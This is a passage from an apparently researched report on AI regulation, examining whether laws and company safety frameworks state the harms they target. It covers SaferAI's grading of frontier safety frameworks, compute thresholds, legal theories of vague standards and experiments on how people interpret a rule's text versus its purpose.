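The ratings may also be unreliable because a language model produced them. CSET reports that the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the rest. Six documents is a small test, and a fuller validation study was still under way when the researchers published their 2026 results. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns that the model tends to overrate how well documents cover risks when they contain language about governance. This matters most for "governance failure", which has 107 top scores, more than any other risk.

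Such errors could make the paper's reported share of detailed treatment too low, if the model counts stray phrases as brief mentions, or too high, if it mistakes general procedures for measures against a particular risk. The main finding looks fairly safe for security weaknesses, where 186 of the 259 brief mentions would have to be false before detailed treatment reached half, but for toxic content four false mentions would be enough.

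### An earlier count by hand

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* covers eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 company policies from nine AI developers. It sorts the risks they name into 314 types, grouped into 45 broader categories. The researchers read every line themselves and deliberately used no language models. The results are now mainly of historical interest because President Trump has since rescinded the executive order that represented the United States, and the study predates the EU's Code of Practice.

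The figure of 314 depends heavily on how finely the researchers divided the risks. Sixty of the types pair a kind of discrimination with one of 20 characteristics, such as race, age or pregnancy. Another 72 pair a kind of privacy violation with a kind of data. Another team could have counted discrimination and privacy violations as two types instead of 132.

The comparison within EU law is more useful because it separates naming a harm from attaching a duty to it. The researchers found 23 of their 45 categories in the AI Act and the EU's data protection law when they included recitals. Only seven of the categories came with mandatory requirements in the AI Act, so the Act can seem much more thorough when judged by the harms it names than by the duties it imposes.

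The companies' policies together named more risks than the governments' did. But the company documents were mostly acceptable use policies, which list what customers may not do with a model, and the researchers left out safety frameworks. A company can ban "harassment" without explaining who would suffer or how badly. The taxonomy divides harassment into 11 kinds, and no company named more than six.

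A longer list of risks isn't always better. The researchers point out that some risks in Chinese companies' policies, such as "subverting state power", amount to censorship. They also conclude that vague AI regulation "may create gaps in enforcement". That is plausible, but they compared the wording of policies and did not study enforcement.

### Grading twelve safety frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, graded 12 companies' frameworks in much more depth. Its study *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. On each criterion, a framework can score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. A score of 50% means the framework gives decent information but leaves important gaps.

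The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them (mainly through safeguards), and governance. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best score any company received on each criterion would reach 54%. SaferAI deliberately chose a demanding standard, so 34% doesn't mean Anthropic failed an easy test.

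Two parts of the grading come close to the checklist. Risk modeling covers how a harm would come about, step by step, which is the pathway. Risk tolerance covers the most risk a company will accept, which involves both the severity of a harm and its probability. The table shows these scores for seven of the companies:

| Company | Overall | Risk modeling | Risk tolerance | Risk treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
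| Anthropic | 34% | 29% | 7% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 18% | 16% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 41% | 22% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 13% | 4% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 5% | 7% | 28% |
| xAI | 16% | 31% | 13% | 5% |
| Cohere | 8% | 9% | 3% | 12% |

SaferAI graded Meta and xAI highest on risk modeling. Meta matched each catastrophic outcome with a threat scenario. xAI listed five steps toward a biological or chemical weapon at which its models should withhold help: planning the attack, getting around supply controls, obtaining materials, understanding the science and carrying out the laboratory work. SaferAI considered this list the best example in any of the frameworks. The list no longer describes xAI's policy, because the June 2026 framework doesn't set out its scenarios. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have also replaced the versions that SaferAI graded.

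Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% on looking before release for risks that nobody has thought of yet, and the other three scored no more than 10%. This supports the American Enterprise Institute's point that lists of AI risks tend to contain only those that somebody has already encountered.

### How one criterion works

One criterion scores companies on whether they describe, at least in words, the most risk they will accept in each area of their framework. xAI scored 50%. It got credit for focusing on requests that carried a risk of more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It lost marks because it set no limit for loss of control, the other risk in its framework. Meta scored 75% for describing the outcomes it wanted to prevent in each area. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to "severe harm" without defining it.

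SaferAI then averages xAI's 50% with its scores on two other criteria, which require probabilities. xAI scored 0% on both, so its average is about 17%. That average makes up 80% of the risk tolerance score. The other 20% depends on how the company chose its limits. xAI scored 0% there too, so its risk tolerance score is 13%. The original 50% adds only about 1.2 percentage points to xAI's overall score.

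This also explains why every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance. A company that described its limits perfectly in words, but gave no probabilities and didn't explain how it chose the limits, would get only 27%. The low scores partly reflect missing probabilities, and a company can score low even if it clearly states the amount of harm. California's SB 53 would also lose marks for this, because it gives a casualty figure but doesn't state how likely the casualties must be.

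Some of the grades are debatable. OpenAI received 10% on one of the probability criteria for its numerical definition of severe harm, although it gave no probability. xAI also gave a number of deaths without a probability, but received 0%. Meta's lead over xAI in describing limits is also less impressive than it looks. According to SaferAI, Meta's framework didn't mention loss of control, so Meta couldn't lose marks for failing to set a limit there. It did lose marks for the omission under another criterion.

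Readers can find such cases because SaferAI publishes its reasoning for all 780 grades. It also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%. Other graders rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies' safety practices, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead. SaferAI says the rankings differ because it focuses on what the frameworks promise, while other assessments also count safety research and reports on particular models.

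### Clear harms and thin safeguards

xAI came second on risk modeling but last of the 12 companies on risk treatment, with 5%. On protecting its model weights from theft, its framework offered little more than a statement that the company had "implemented appropriate information security standards", which earned 0%. Microsoft had the opposite profile. It scored 5% on risk modeling and 28% on risk treatment, the third-best result. Amazon devoted nearly three pages to security, down to the encryption standards it uses, but scored only 11% on explaining how harm would come about.

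Across all 12 companies, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.2, which is weak and could easily be due to chance with so few companies. This result doesn't support the idea that companies that describe a harm clearly are also clear about their safeguards.

The grades also don't measure whether a company keeps its promises. SaferAI takes each framework at face value, so a company with excellent private safeguards and a short document scores badly. A company could also score well for defining a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI notes, for example, that xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

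## Arguments for and against stating the harm

The arguments for stating the harm are mostly about applying a rule to unclear cases or changing it after it takes effect. Several arguments against are about the drafting stage, when the drafters need votes or want to keep information from an enemy.

### Settling unclear cases

Judges have long interpreted laws by considering the harm they were meant to prevent. In Heydon's Case (England, 1584), the judges held that a court should ask what "mischief" Parliament meant to remedy and choose the reading that suppresses it. Lawyers call the modern version purposive interpretation. The Court of Justice of the European Union routinely considers a provision's objectives along with its wording and context. Many American judges put more weight on the words, but often turn to the purpose when the words are unclear.

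Compute thresholds could give judges many unclear cases. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations leaves open. If a developer uses one model to write training data for another, does the computing power used to write the data count toward the threshold? Does the computing power used to try an experimental training technique count if the technique doesn't improve the model?

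Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for ordinary training, 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to generate data and 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> on a technique that fails. If the threshold is a proxy for dangerous ability, a court has good reason to count the operations that generated the data, because the data made the model more capable, and to ignore those used on the failed technique. The total is then 9.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the rule does not apply. If the threshold is a proxy for the developer's budget, all the operations count, the total is 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the rule applies.

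Companies have to answer such questions long before a court does. If the rule states its purpose, their lawyers can at least all base their arguments on it.

However, a law often has more than one purpose. The findings in California's SB 53 mention both catastrophic risk and the wish to spare smaller companies, so each side in this example could quote them. The US Supreme Court observed in 1987 that no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs. A purpose clause helps most when it also shows how far the legislature wanted to pursue that purpose.

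A clear purpose also can't fix a badly drafted duty. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill against algorithmic discrimination that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions materially affected people's access to jobs and services. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because the platform's algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected businesses to depend on judges to reject such readings as absurd. But a judge who considered the bill's purpose might well have accepted this one, since an algorithm that shows a job mainly to men could be discriminating against women.

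### Correcting a proxy and judging the results

Someone has to notice when a proxy no longer tracks the harm. Supporters of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, intended its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

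Whether the threshold failed here depends on its purpose. If legislators feared cyberattacks, omitting a small model that codes very well was a serious gap. If they feared biological weapons, they would have needed to know how capable o1-mini was in biology. If they wanted to reach the largest developers, the gap hardly mattered, because OpenAI was likely to train a bigger model soon.

A regulator can also adjust one proxy to match another without mentioning harm. For example, the EU could keep raising its compute threshold to cover only models near the frontier. That would keep the list of covered models up to date, but it wouldn't show whether those models were dangerous.

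Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models, for instance companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They expect this figure to need changing less often. But spending is also a proxy. A company that spends little to copy a stronger model could pose a serious danger if the targeted harm is a biological weapon, but a minor one if it is the failure of an AI system that half the economy relies on. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends using technical proxies sparingly and aiming regulation at uses and their impact.

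Evaluating a rule also requires knowing which harm it targets. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) lists three tests for a regulatory instrument: it should reduce the harm, make few mistakes in either direction, and cost less than the harm it averts. An evaluator can't apply any of these tests without knowing what harm to look for and whose losses to count. AEI complains that current risk management processes judge costs by their effect on the developer's objectives rather than society's.

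For a common harm, such as discrimination in hiring, an evaluator can compare outcomes before and after the rule. This comparison hardly works for rare catastrophes. Even if a rule halved the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack from 2% to 1%, the chance of ten years without an attack would rise only from about 82% to 90%, so an evaluator could learn almost nothing about the rule from ten years without one. An evaluator who knew the pathway to the harm could measure an earlier step, such as how much further beginners get in a laboratory when they use a model. Stating the pathway to a rare harm therefore probably helps an evaluator more than stating a number of deaths.

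### Starting with the harm

Curl and Rozenshtein build their guide for policymakers around the harm. They ask why a legislature wants to act, how it should design the law, and where in the AI industry it should intervene. They sort the reasons for acting into six groups:

- misinformation and disinformation
- bias in automated decisions
- privacy and surveillance
- economic harm and inequality from automation
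- security threats
- psychological harm

They then discuss seven design factors, such as whether to prevent a harm or respond to it afterwards, and seven kinds of actor, from chip designers to AI users.

The order matters because the harm affects the other two choices. A fake sexual image can spread for days, so a law can still help after the image is made. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove such images once they receive notice. A law against engineered pathogens has to work much earlier, perhaps by placing duties on the model's developer. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that measures early in the supply chain are blunter. A limit on chips, for example, affects hospitals as well as weapons laboratories.

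The guide acknowledges that its groups of harms overlap and are incomplete. For example, a shop that uses AI to charge customers different prices may invade their privacy, cost them money and discriminate against some of them. The guide leaves out environmental damage and copyright. But even naming a harm clearly doesn't make a law valid. Federal courts blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California whose purpose was clear, reasoning that the laws were broad enough to discourage parody and satire.

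Naming the harm also makes it easier for the public to object. Kaminski (2023) warns in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that regulating AI through risk can disguise policy decisions as technical ones. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations looks like a matter for engineers, but anyone can have an opinion about a threshold of 50 deaths. Many people gave their opinions on the 50-death threshold in Anthropic's draft federal bill when it leaked in October 2026.

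Public debate can settle on the wrong detail, though. That may have happened with that draft, since the headlines gave the casualty figure but mostly left out the word "imminent". People also need a way to object, and Kaminski counts the shortage of opportunities for public input among the shortcomings of risk regulation. Naming the harm in a chip export rule gives the public little influence if the agency doesn't have to ask for comments.

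### Harms that have already happened

Some critics think the language of risk draws attention away from people AI has already hurt. Kaminski argues that regulators who focus on risk usually assume a technology will be adopted and try to fix it, without seriously considering whether people should use it at all. She adds that risk regulation works best for harms that are easy to count and typically doesn't compensate the injured.

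Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, makes a similar argument. Regulators traditionally calculate risk by multiplying the probability of an outcome by its impact, which makes little sense for a harm that is already occurring. One of Fry's examples is speech recognition that works badly for some groups of speakers. They have to change how they talk to use it, and casualty figures would not count that harm.

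*Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports by US state committees, finds that the committees treated AI as unavoidable and its harms as individual rather than systemic. When they discussed biased algorithms, they reduced the problem to a need for risk assessments. *AI Harmonics* (2025) adds that most assessment frameworks are designed around the companies that provide or adopt AI and largely overlook the people it harms.

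This criticism supports stating the harm, including who suffers it. But it also shows a danger of precision, since drafters may prefer harms that are easy to quantify. SB 53's severity threshold excludes nearly everything these critics describe.

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that a law against mass-casualty attacks doesn't have to fix speech recognition, and that lawmakers shouldn't wait for victims before addressing engineered pandemics. Colorado's 2024 law shows that drafters can name a harm that is already occurring. The criticism therefore applies much more strongly to a state that passes only a catastrophic risk law and calls it AI regulation than to the law itself.

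Fry also argues that some dangers from the most advanced models are too uncertain for anyone to calculate their probability, and that calling them "risks" therefore suggests more knowledge than anyone has. If she is right, a regulator could still describe the feared event and how bad it would be, but should be wary of estimating its probability as a percentage.

### Agreeing on a duty without agreeing on the reason

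Suppose 30 members of a 100-seat legislature fear biological weapons and think talk of AI replacing workers is alarmist. Another 25 fear mass unemployment and consider the threat of biological weapons far-fetched. All 55 would vote to make developers publish safety plans, but a bill that names either harm may lose the group that doubts it, and fail.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) explains why such silence can be valuable. People in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more particular. Sunstein considers this an important source of social stability and a way for people with different values to show each other respect.

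*Bridging the Gap* (2021) applies the idea to AI policy. It recommends such agreements as a stopgap, mainly when action is urgent and agreement on the underlying questions isn't close. An agreement of this kind may suddenly break down when a new question arises. A carelessly drafted one may also hide that the parties never agreed on a policy, and only add to the many existing sets of broad AI principles.

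Sunstein's theory can also support stating the harm, because the agreements he describes depend on particulars, and "mass deaths from a biological weapon" is quite particular. Two legislators can both want to prevent such an attack even if one cares mainly about national security and the other about future generations. Their bill can name the attack without giving either reason. With an abstract purpose such as "safety", people accept the word but disagree about what it covers.

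So the theory supports leaving the harm unstated mainly when members of a coalition fear different events, as the 55 legislators do. The omission may cause them problems later. When somebody proposes a new compute threshold, one group will want to know how well smaller models do at biology and the other how many jobs those models can replace, and the law will give them no basis for deciding which question matters.

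### Lists, secrets and numbers

A list of harms can lead people to neglect whatever is missing from it. When a law names some things, courts sometimes infer that the legislature meant to exclude others, and a company with a limited safety budget has a reason to spend it on the named harms. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) disputes the assumption that regulators can identify and list AI harms in advance. For example, hundreds of companies' trading agents could react to one another and crash a market, even though an assessment of any single agent might have found nothing wrong.

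Drafters can reduce this problem by leaving the list open, as the EU's Code of Practice does. Saying nothing about harm is a worse solution, because it gives companies no particular reason to search for unforeseen risks. Most of the safety frameworks that SaferAI graded included no such search before release, although the companies were free to write whatever they liked.

Secrecy is a good reason to withhold some details. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a law describing especially dangerous algorithms might reveal valuable secrets to foreign adversaries. But secrecy doesn't justify leaving a casualty figure out of either a law or a company's safety framework.

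They also warn against making a law apply only to models with dangerous properties, because that would give developers a reason not to look for those properties. This is a strong argument about what should trigger a law, but it doesn't count against naming the danger in a purpose clause if something else, such as spending, determines who has to comply.

Critics object that severity thresholds seem to permit any harm below the line. This is a real problem for public perception, as Anthropic discovered, but the objection is less convincing as a prediction of how companies will behave. A developer can stop training just below a compute threshold, but it cannot design a model so that the worst attack it enables falls just below a casualty threshold. Casualty thresholds are therefore much harder to exploit, although companies can still produce optimistic casualty estimates. Drafters can also set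 lower thresholds for milder duties, as SB 53 does for reporting some incidents.

### When companies can't predict what the law requires

Economists have studied vague duties far more than vague harms. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content is decided before people act, from standards, whose content is decided afterwards. He treats the law's complexity as a separate question.

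Officials who write a rule work out the right behavior once, while under a standard each company has to predict what a court will decide. If the research for a rule cost $5 million and legal advice under a standard cost $100,000 per decision, the rule would become cheaper after 50 decisions. Drivers make that many decisions about speed almost immediately, but a handful of frontier developers may not make 50 comparable decisions before the technology changes. Standards are therefore more attractive for frontier AI than for driving. A stated harm is also more useful to companies under a standard than under a rule, because it helps them predict what a court will decide.

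Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, examine what happens when companies have to guess what the law requires. One of their examples is a railroad whose sparks may set fire to neighboring fields. The railroad creates more risk if it runs more trains or spends less on preventing sparks. If *x* is the level of risk, *B(x)* is the railroad's benefit and *L(x)* is the expected cost to others, the best level for society maximizes *B(x)* − *L(x)*.

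The railroad doesn't know exactly how much risk a court will permit. *F(x)* is the probability that the court's limit turns out to be below *x*, which makes the railroad liable. If a liable company pays for all the harm, its expected profit is:

*P(x)* = *B(x)* − *F(x)L(x)*

Uncertainty weakens the company's reason to be careful, because the company might escape liability. It can also make the company too careful, because taking more care reduces its chance of having to pay anything at all. Calfee and Craswell compare [1 − *F(x\*)*]*L′(x\*)* with *F′(x\*)L(x\*)* at the socially best level *x\**, where the prime marks a rate of change. The company takes too much risk if the first quantity is larger and too little if the second is larger.

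The following example uses invented numbers, in millions of dollars, to compare two cases in which an AI company chooses how to release a model. In both cases, the company has a 50% chance of liability if it chooses the release that is best for society. The cases differ in how much that chance changes when the company takes more or less care.

| Release | Benefit to company | Expected cost to others | Benefit minus cost | Slightly vague duty: chance of liability | Slightly vague duty: expected profit | Very vague duty: chance of liability | Very vague duty: expected profit |
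|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | 200 | 80 | 120 | 5% | **196** | 45% | 164 |
| Best for society | 230 | 100 | 130 | 50% | 180 | 50% | 180 |
| Lax | 270 | 150 | 120 | 95% | 127.5 | 55% | **187.5** |

Under the slightly vague duty, the company chooses the very cautious release because caution almost eliminates its chance of liability. It gives up $30 million in benefits and prevents $20 million in harm. Under the very vague duty, caution hardly affects the chance of liability, so the company chooses the lax release, gaining $40 million and causing another $50 million in harm.

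The effect of vagueness also depends on the penalty. If a court charges a company only for the harm beyond what the law allows, Calfee and Craswell find that vagueness can cause too little compliance but not too much. A slight violation costs almost nothing, so the company has no reason to leave a margin of safety. Small fixed fines deter even less. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, and the lax release would still be the most profitable choice in both cases after one such fine.

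Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, add that a company gains nothing by exceeding a legal requirement by a wide margin, but greater uncertainty makes a regulator's disapproval more likely. They think this explains why large, well-advised companies ask agencies to clarify vague standards, and even accept less favorable rules if they are clear.

All of this theory is about how clear the duty is. In Calfee and Craswell's model, the company knows how much harm it causes and is uncertain only about the legal limit. If it also knew the limit, and the limit were set at the best level for society, it would comply exactly, without needing to know why the limit was there. A vaguely stated harm should therefore weaken compliance only when it makes the duty harder to predict, as in "take reasonable care that AI is safe". Even then, clarifying the harm won't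 always bring a company closer to the ideal level of care. It could move the company in the example from the very vague duty to the slightly vague one, and so from too little care to too much.

### Predictions to test

The arguments lead to nine predictions, some of which could turn out to be wrong without affecting the others.

| Stage | Prediction | Concerns the harm or the duty? | What would count against it |
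|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | If the duty is precise, companies comply about equally well whether or not the rule states the harm | Harm | Companies follow the same precise duty clearly better, or worse, when they know its purpose |
| Compliance | If the duty is vague, companies interpret it more consistently when the rule states the harm | Both | Their interpretations differ just as much |
| Compliance | A vague duty leads to too much care or too little, depending on the penalty and the degree of uncertainty | Duty | Companies always err in the same direction |
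| Compliance | Companies stop just short of precise proxies, even when the rule states the harm | Duty | Few companies do so when they could save money by it |
| Compliance | Companies neglect harms that a closed list leaves out | Harm | They work equally hard on comparable harms that are not on the list |
| Evaluation | Evaluators measure the harm, or steps toward it, when the rule states it, and otherwise mostly count filings | Harm | They measure the same things in both cases |
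| Evaluation | For rare catastrophes, a stated pathway helps evaluators more than a severity threshold does | Harm | Evaluators reach firm conclusions from the threshold alone |
| Revision | Officials correct a poor proxy sooner, and in a more suitable direction, when the rule links it to a harm | Harm | They revise unexplained proxies just as quickly and sensibly |
| Revision | Coalitions that leave the harm unstated pass rules more easily but split when they revise them | Harm | They stay together, or had no easier time passing the rule |

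Comparing rules that state a harm clearly with rules that state it vaguely would be a poor test of most of these predictions. Drafters who describe a harm carefully may also write clearer duties, and a rule against discrimination differs from a rule meant to prevent pandemics in many ways besides its wording. Better evidence would come from cases in which the duty stays the same and only the stated purpose changes. Researchers can create such cases in experiments, but legislatures rarely produce them.

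## Experiments on vague rules and stated purposes

In the experiments described here, researchers varied how precisely a rule states the duty, how likely punishment is, and whether an act breaks a rule's text or its purpose. None of the experiments changed only the stated harm while keeping the duty the same, so they give only indirect evidence about vagueness in the stated harm.

### Vague duties and uncertain punishment

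Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, gave several hundred students in Israel and the United States versions of one hypothetical scenario and asked about their attitudes toward complying. The versions had the same expected sanction, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, and differed only in the source of the uncertainty.

Feldman and Teichman found that people are less likely to comply when the content of the law is unclear than when the law is clear but enforcement is patchy. Suppose the fine is $1,000. If the law clearly bans an act but the authorities catch only half of offenders, the expected fine is $500. It is also $500 if the authorities catch everyone but there is a 50% chance that a court will decide the law allows the act. Someone who considered only the expected fine would behave the same way in both cases.

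One plausible explanation is that people who break a clear law know they are doing it, while an unclear law lets them believe they have done nothing wrong. If so, a vague duty weakens compliance more than Calfee and Craswell's calculation implies. But a developer that has to file a plan for any model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would know it had broken the rule if it didn't file, even if nobody had told it what the plan was for.

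Uncertainty about getting caught can have the opposite effect. In *Ambiguity and legal compliance*, 1,147 experienced drivers watched videos of a car speeding on an interstate highway under varied circumstances. Drivers generally chose to speed less as the chance of being caught became more ambiguous, especially when that chance seemed low. A regulator might therefore gain by keeping its inspection dates secret, but the finding doesn't support keeping the duty itself vague.

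In *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance*, Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018) had participants edit a document under either detailed or general instructions. They also varied whether participants were monitored and whether the instructions appealed to good faith. They expected detailed instructions combined with monitoring to improve compliance but harm performance and trust. In this task, where people needed guidance, detailed instructions led to better performance than vague ones. A law that lists what a safety plan must contain may likewise produce better plans than one that asks companies to "address risks".

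### When the text and the purpose conflict

A precise rule usually covers some harmless acts and misses some harmful ones. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested how people judge such cases. They told 272 volunteers that a dog had run around a restaurant barking, and that the owner had then banned dogs to spare customers the nuisance. Each volunteer then judged four of eight incidents.

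| What the customer brought | Share who said the customer broke the rule | Average rating for bothering other customers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A dog in a pig costume | 98% | 4.7 |
| A misbehaved dog | 96% | 4.9 |
| A quiet dog that people mistake for a toy | 90% | 2.6 |
| A guide dog | 48% | 2.5 |
| A stuffed dog | 44% | 3.1 |
| A robot dog | 27% | 4.6 |
| A cat | 23% | 3.8 |
| A goldfish | 7% | 2.2 |

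Most people condemned the quiet dog, which bothered hardly anyone, and excused the robot dog, which was nearly as annoying as a real one. Volunteers gave the guide dog and the quiet dog about the same ratings for how much each counted as a dog and how much it bothered customers, yet about half of them excused the guide dog. Those who excused it were probably thinking of the owner's need for the dog, which neither the rule's text nor its stated purpose mentions.

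In another of their studies, 200 volunteers judged four rules, including a ban on shoes in the house, which was meant to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks only the text of that rule, while a guest with muddy bare feet breaks only its purpose. Across the four rules, the chance that a volunteer found a violation was 62% when an act broke only the text and 22% when it broke only the purpose.

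The volunteers always knew the purpose, so the experiment can't show what difference stating it makes, but it does show that stating a purpose doesn't by itself close a loophole. Suppose a developer stops training at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just below a threshold meant to prevent biological weapons. Most of these volunteers would probably say that the developer, like the guest with muddy feet, had followed the rule, even if its model could help someone make a pathogen.

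The preference for the text also depended on how the researchers asked. In a study of 364 people, some participants judged only whether someone had broken the rule, or judged both that and whether the act fitted the rule's wording. On a seven-point scale, they gave acts that broke only the text an average of 3.46 and acts that broke only the purpose 3.54, which is almost the same. Among participants who also judged whether the person was morally to blame, the averages were 4.58 and 3.45, so the preference for the text returned. Once people could express moral disapproval separately, they seem to have treated the question about the rule as a question about its wording. A company whose lawyers decide what the law requires while a separate team decides what is safe may make the same division.

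*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen et al., 2022) reports studies with 5,794 participants in total. A survey experiment across 15 countries found a general preference for the letter of a rule over its spirit, though the strength of that preference varied widely. Legal experts were more inclined than other people to set their moral views aside. In a separate game, two players who couldn't communicate had an incentive to interpret a rule in the same way, and this made them keep more closely to its literal meaning. A company that has to guess how a regulator will read a rule is in a similar position, because both can see the wording but may have different ideas of the rule's purpose.

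Interpreting a rule by its purpose can also increase bias. Katz, a researcher at Bar-Ilan University, told 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners how to interpret a law. Sympathy for one side swayed them less when they focused on the law's plain meaning than when they focused on the legislature's intention or on policy. An official who sympathizes with a struggling start-up or dislikes a large AI company might therefore find it easier to favor one side if the rule is open to arguments about its purpose.

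### How far readers disagree about a text

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure a rule's ambiguity by how much people disagree about what it allows. They wrote 20 university speech policies, from platitudes about a "welcoming environment" to precise legal tests, and paired them with 20 real campus controversies. Thirty Americans, split evenly among Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged each policy. The disagreement score is 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the average judgment, from 0 to 1, that a policy permits a case. The score is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.36 when nine people in ten say the case is permitted, and 1 when opinion splits evenly.

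The researchers also had a language model play 30 different people. Its scores had a moderate correlation (0.48) with the human scores. When they asked a model directly how ambiguous each policy was, its answers correlated much less with human disagreement. A text can sound decisive and still divide its readers, which is a reason to distrust anyone's impression that a rule is clear, even a human expert's.

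Dong and colleagues then tested whether ambiguity helps people agree, as the argument about legislative coalitions suggests. In four online discussions about ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria, more ambiguous statements did not win broader support from opposing groups. In British discussion groups, ambiguous statements drew less strong agreement but almost as much disagreement. This is only weak evidence against the coalition argument, because the researchers did not assign the wording at random, used simulated readers to measure ambiguity, and studied members of the public commenting online rather than legislators bargaining over votes.

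He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, studied rules that apply to an AI model instead of a company. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and had five other language models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

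The researchers then gave a single model 12 ways of interpreting a rule. For five rules, small changes in wording nearly eliminated disagreement among the 12 interpretations. On a scale where 0 means full agreement and 1 an even split, average disagreement over "minimize overall threats to humanity" was 0.41. It fell to 0.03 when the rule became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". The new wording is no clearer about the harm, since "global risks" could mean almost anything. Disagreement probably fell because the duty changed from minimizing threats to prioritizing certain actions.

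Agreement isn't the same as a good interpretation, however. Another rule required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture, and the revision told it only not to promote or condone it. A soup recipe neither opposes nor condones torture, so it meets only the revised rule, which is easier to apply partly because it demands less. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) gives a reason for caution about all such work, reporting that language models' answers to questions of legal interpretation were unstable and at best moderately correlated with people's.

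Human experts also disagree about AI law. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six people with legal training took a course on the EU's AI Act and then assessed excerpts of technical documentation for compliance. Three of them read each excerpt, and their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Act describes many harms in its recitals, so a long account of harm evidently doesn't make experts unanimous. They might have disagreed more without the recitals, but the study didn't test this.

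### An experiment with AI rules

In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (2022), Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand American managers to see different proposed AI regulations, then asked them about ethical issues and their plans to adopt AI. According to Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices*, managers gave the number of business processes, from zero to "10 or more", in which they would adopt AI during the next year. The average answer was about 3.4.

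Reading about regulation made managers attach more importance to safety, privacy, discrimination and transparency, and plan to use AI in fewer processes. They also planned to spend more on AI strategy, including ethics, and less on things like training staff or buying AI software.

This experiment is the most relevant to AI rules and stated harms, because it suggests that a rule can direct managers' attention to a harm as well as impose a duty. But Cuéllar and colleagues didn't hold the duty fixed while changing the stated harm, and they measured intentions, not compliance. None of the experiments here tested whether companies follow an AI rule better when they know its purpose.

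### From individuals to companies

Large AI companies probably also favor text over purpose, and their preference may be stronger, since lawyers advise them and legal experts are more textualist than other people. The effect Feldman and Teichman found is less certain to apply to companies. If students disobey unclear laws because they feel excused, a company that formally calculates its legal risk might be less affected. But employees make those calculations, and they can persuade themselves that an unclear law permits what they already want to do.

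Consulting a lawyer doesn't remove the uncertainty about how a court will rule. In *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?*, 215 law students predicted how courts would decide four cases. The results largely supported the theory that lawyers' predictions often vary widely and depend strongly on their own views of the case. A company that wants to release a model could therefore ask several lawyers and follow the most favorable advice.

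In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) entered six imaginary AI projects into eight online questionnaires that are supposed to explain what the Act requires. The 48 resulting reports often used uncertain or conditional language, and their recommendations often repeated the legal duties without naming concrete steps. The study was not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that small firms without lawyers may struggle with the Act's duties well before they consider the purpose behind them.

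A stated purpose could be more useful to a company than to a student answering a survey, because the company deals with the regulator repeatedly. The company can ask what an unclear rule means, and if it exploits a loophole, the regulator may close the loophole and trust the company less. A company that knows the rule's purpose can better predict which loopholes the regulator will close.

Large stakes could outweigh these effects. SB 53's fines are small compared with the revenue from a successful model, so a company may care more about lawsuits, customers and its reputation than about the fines. An experiment with small payments can't show how a company would balance these concerns.

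### The experiment that would answer the question

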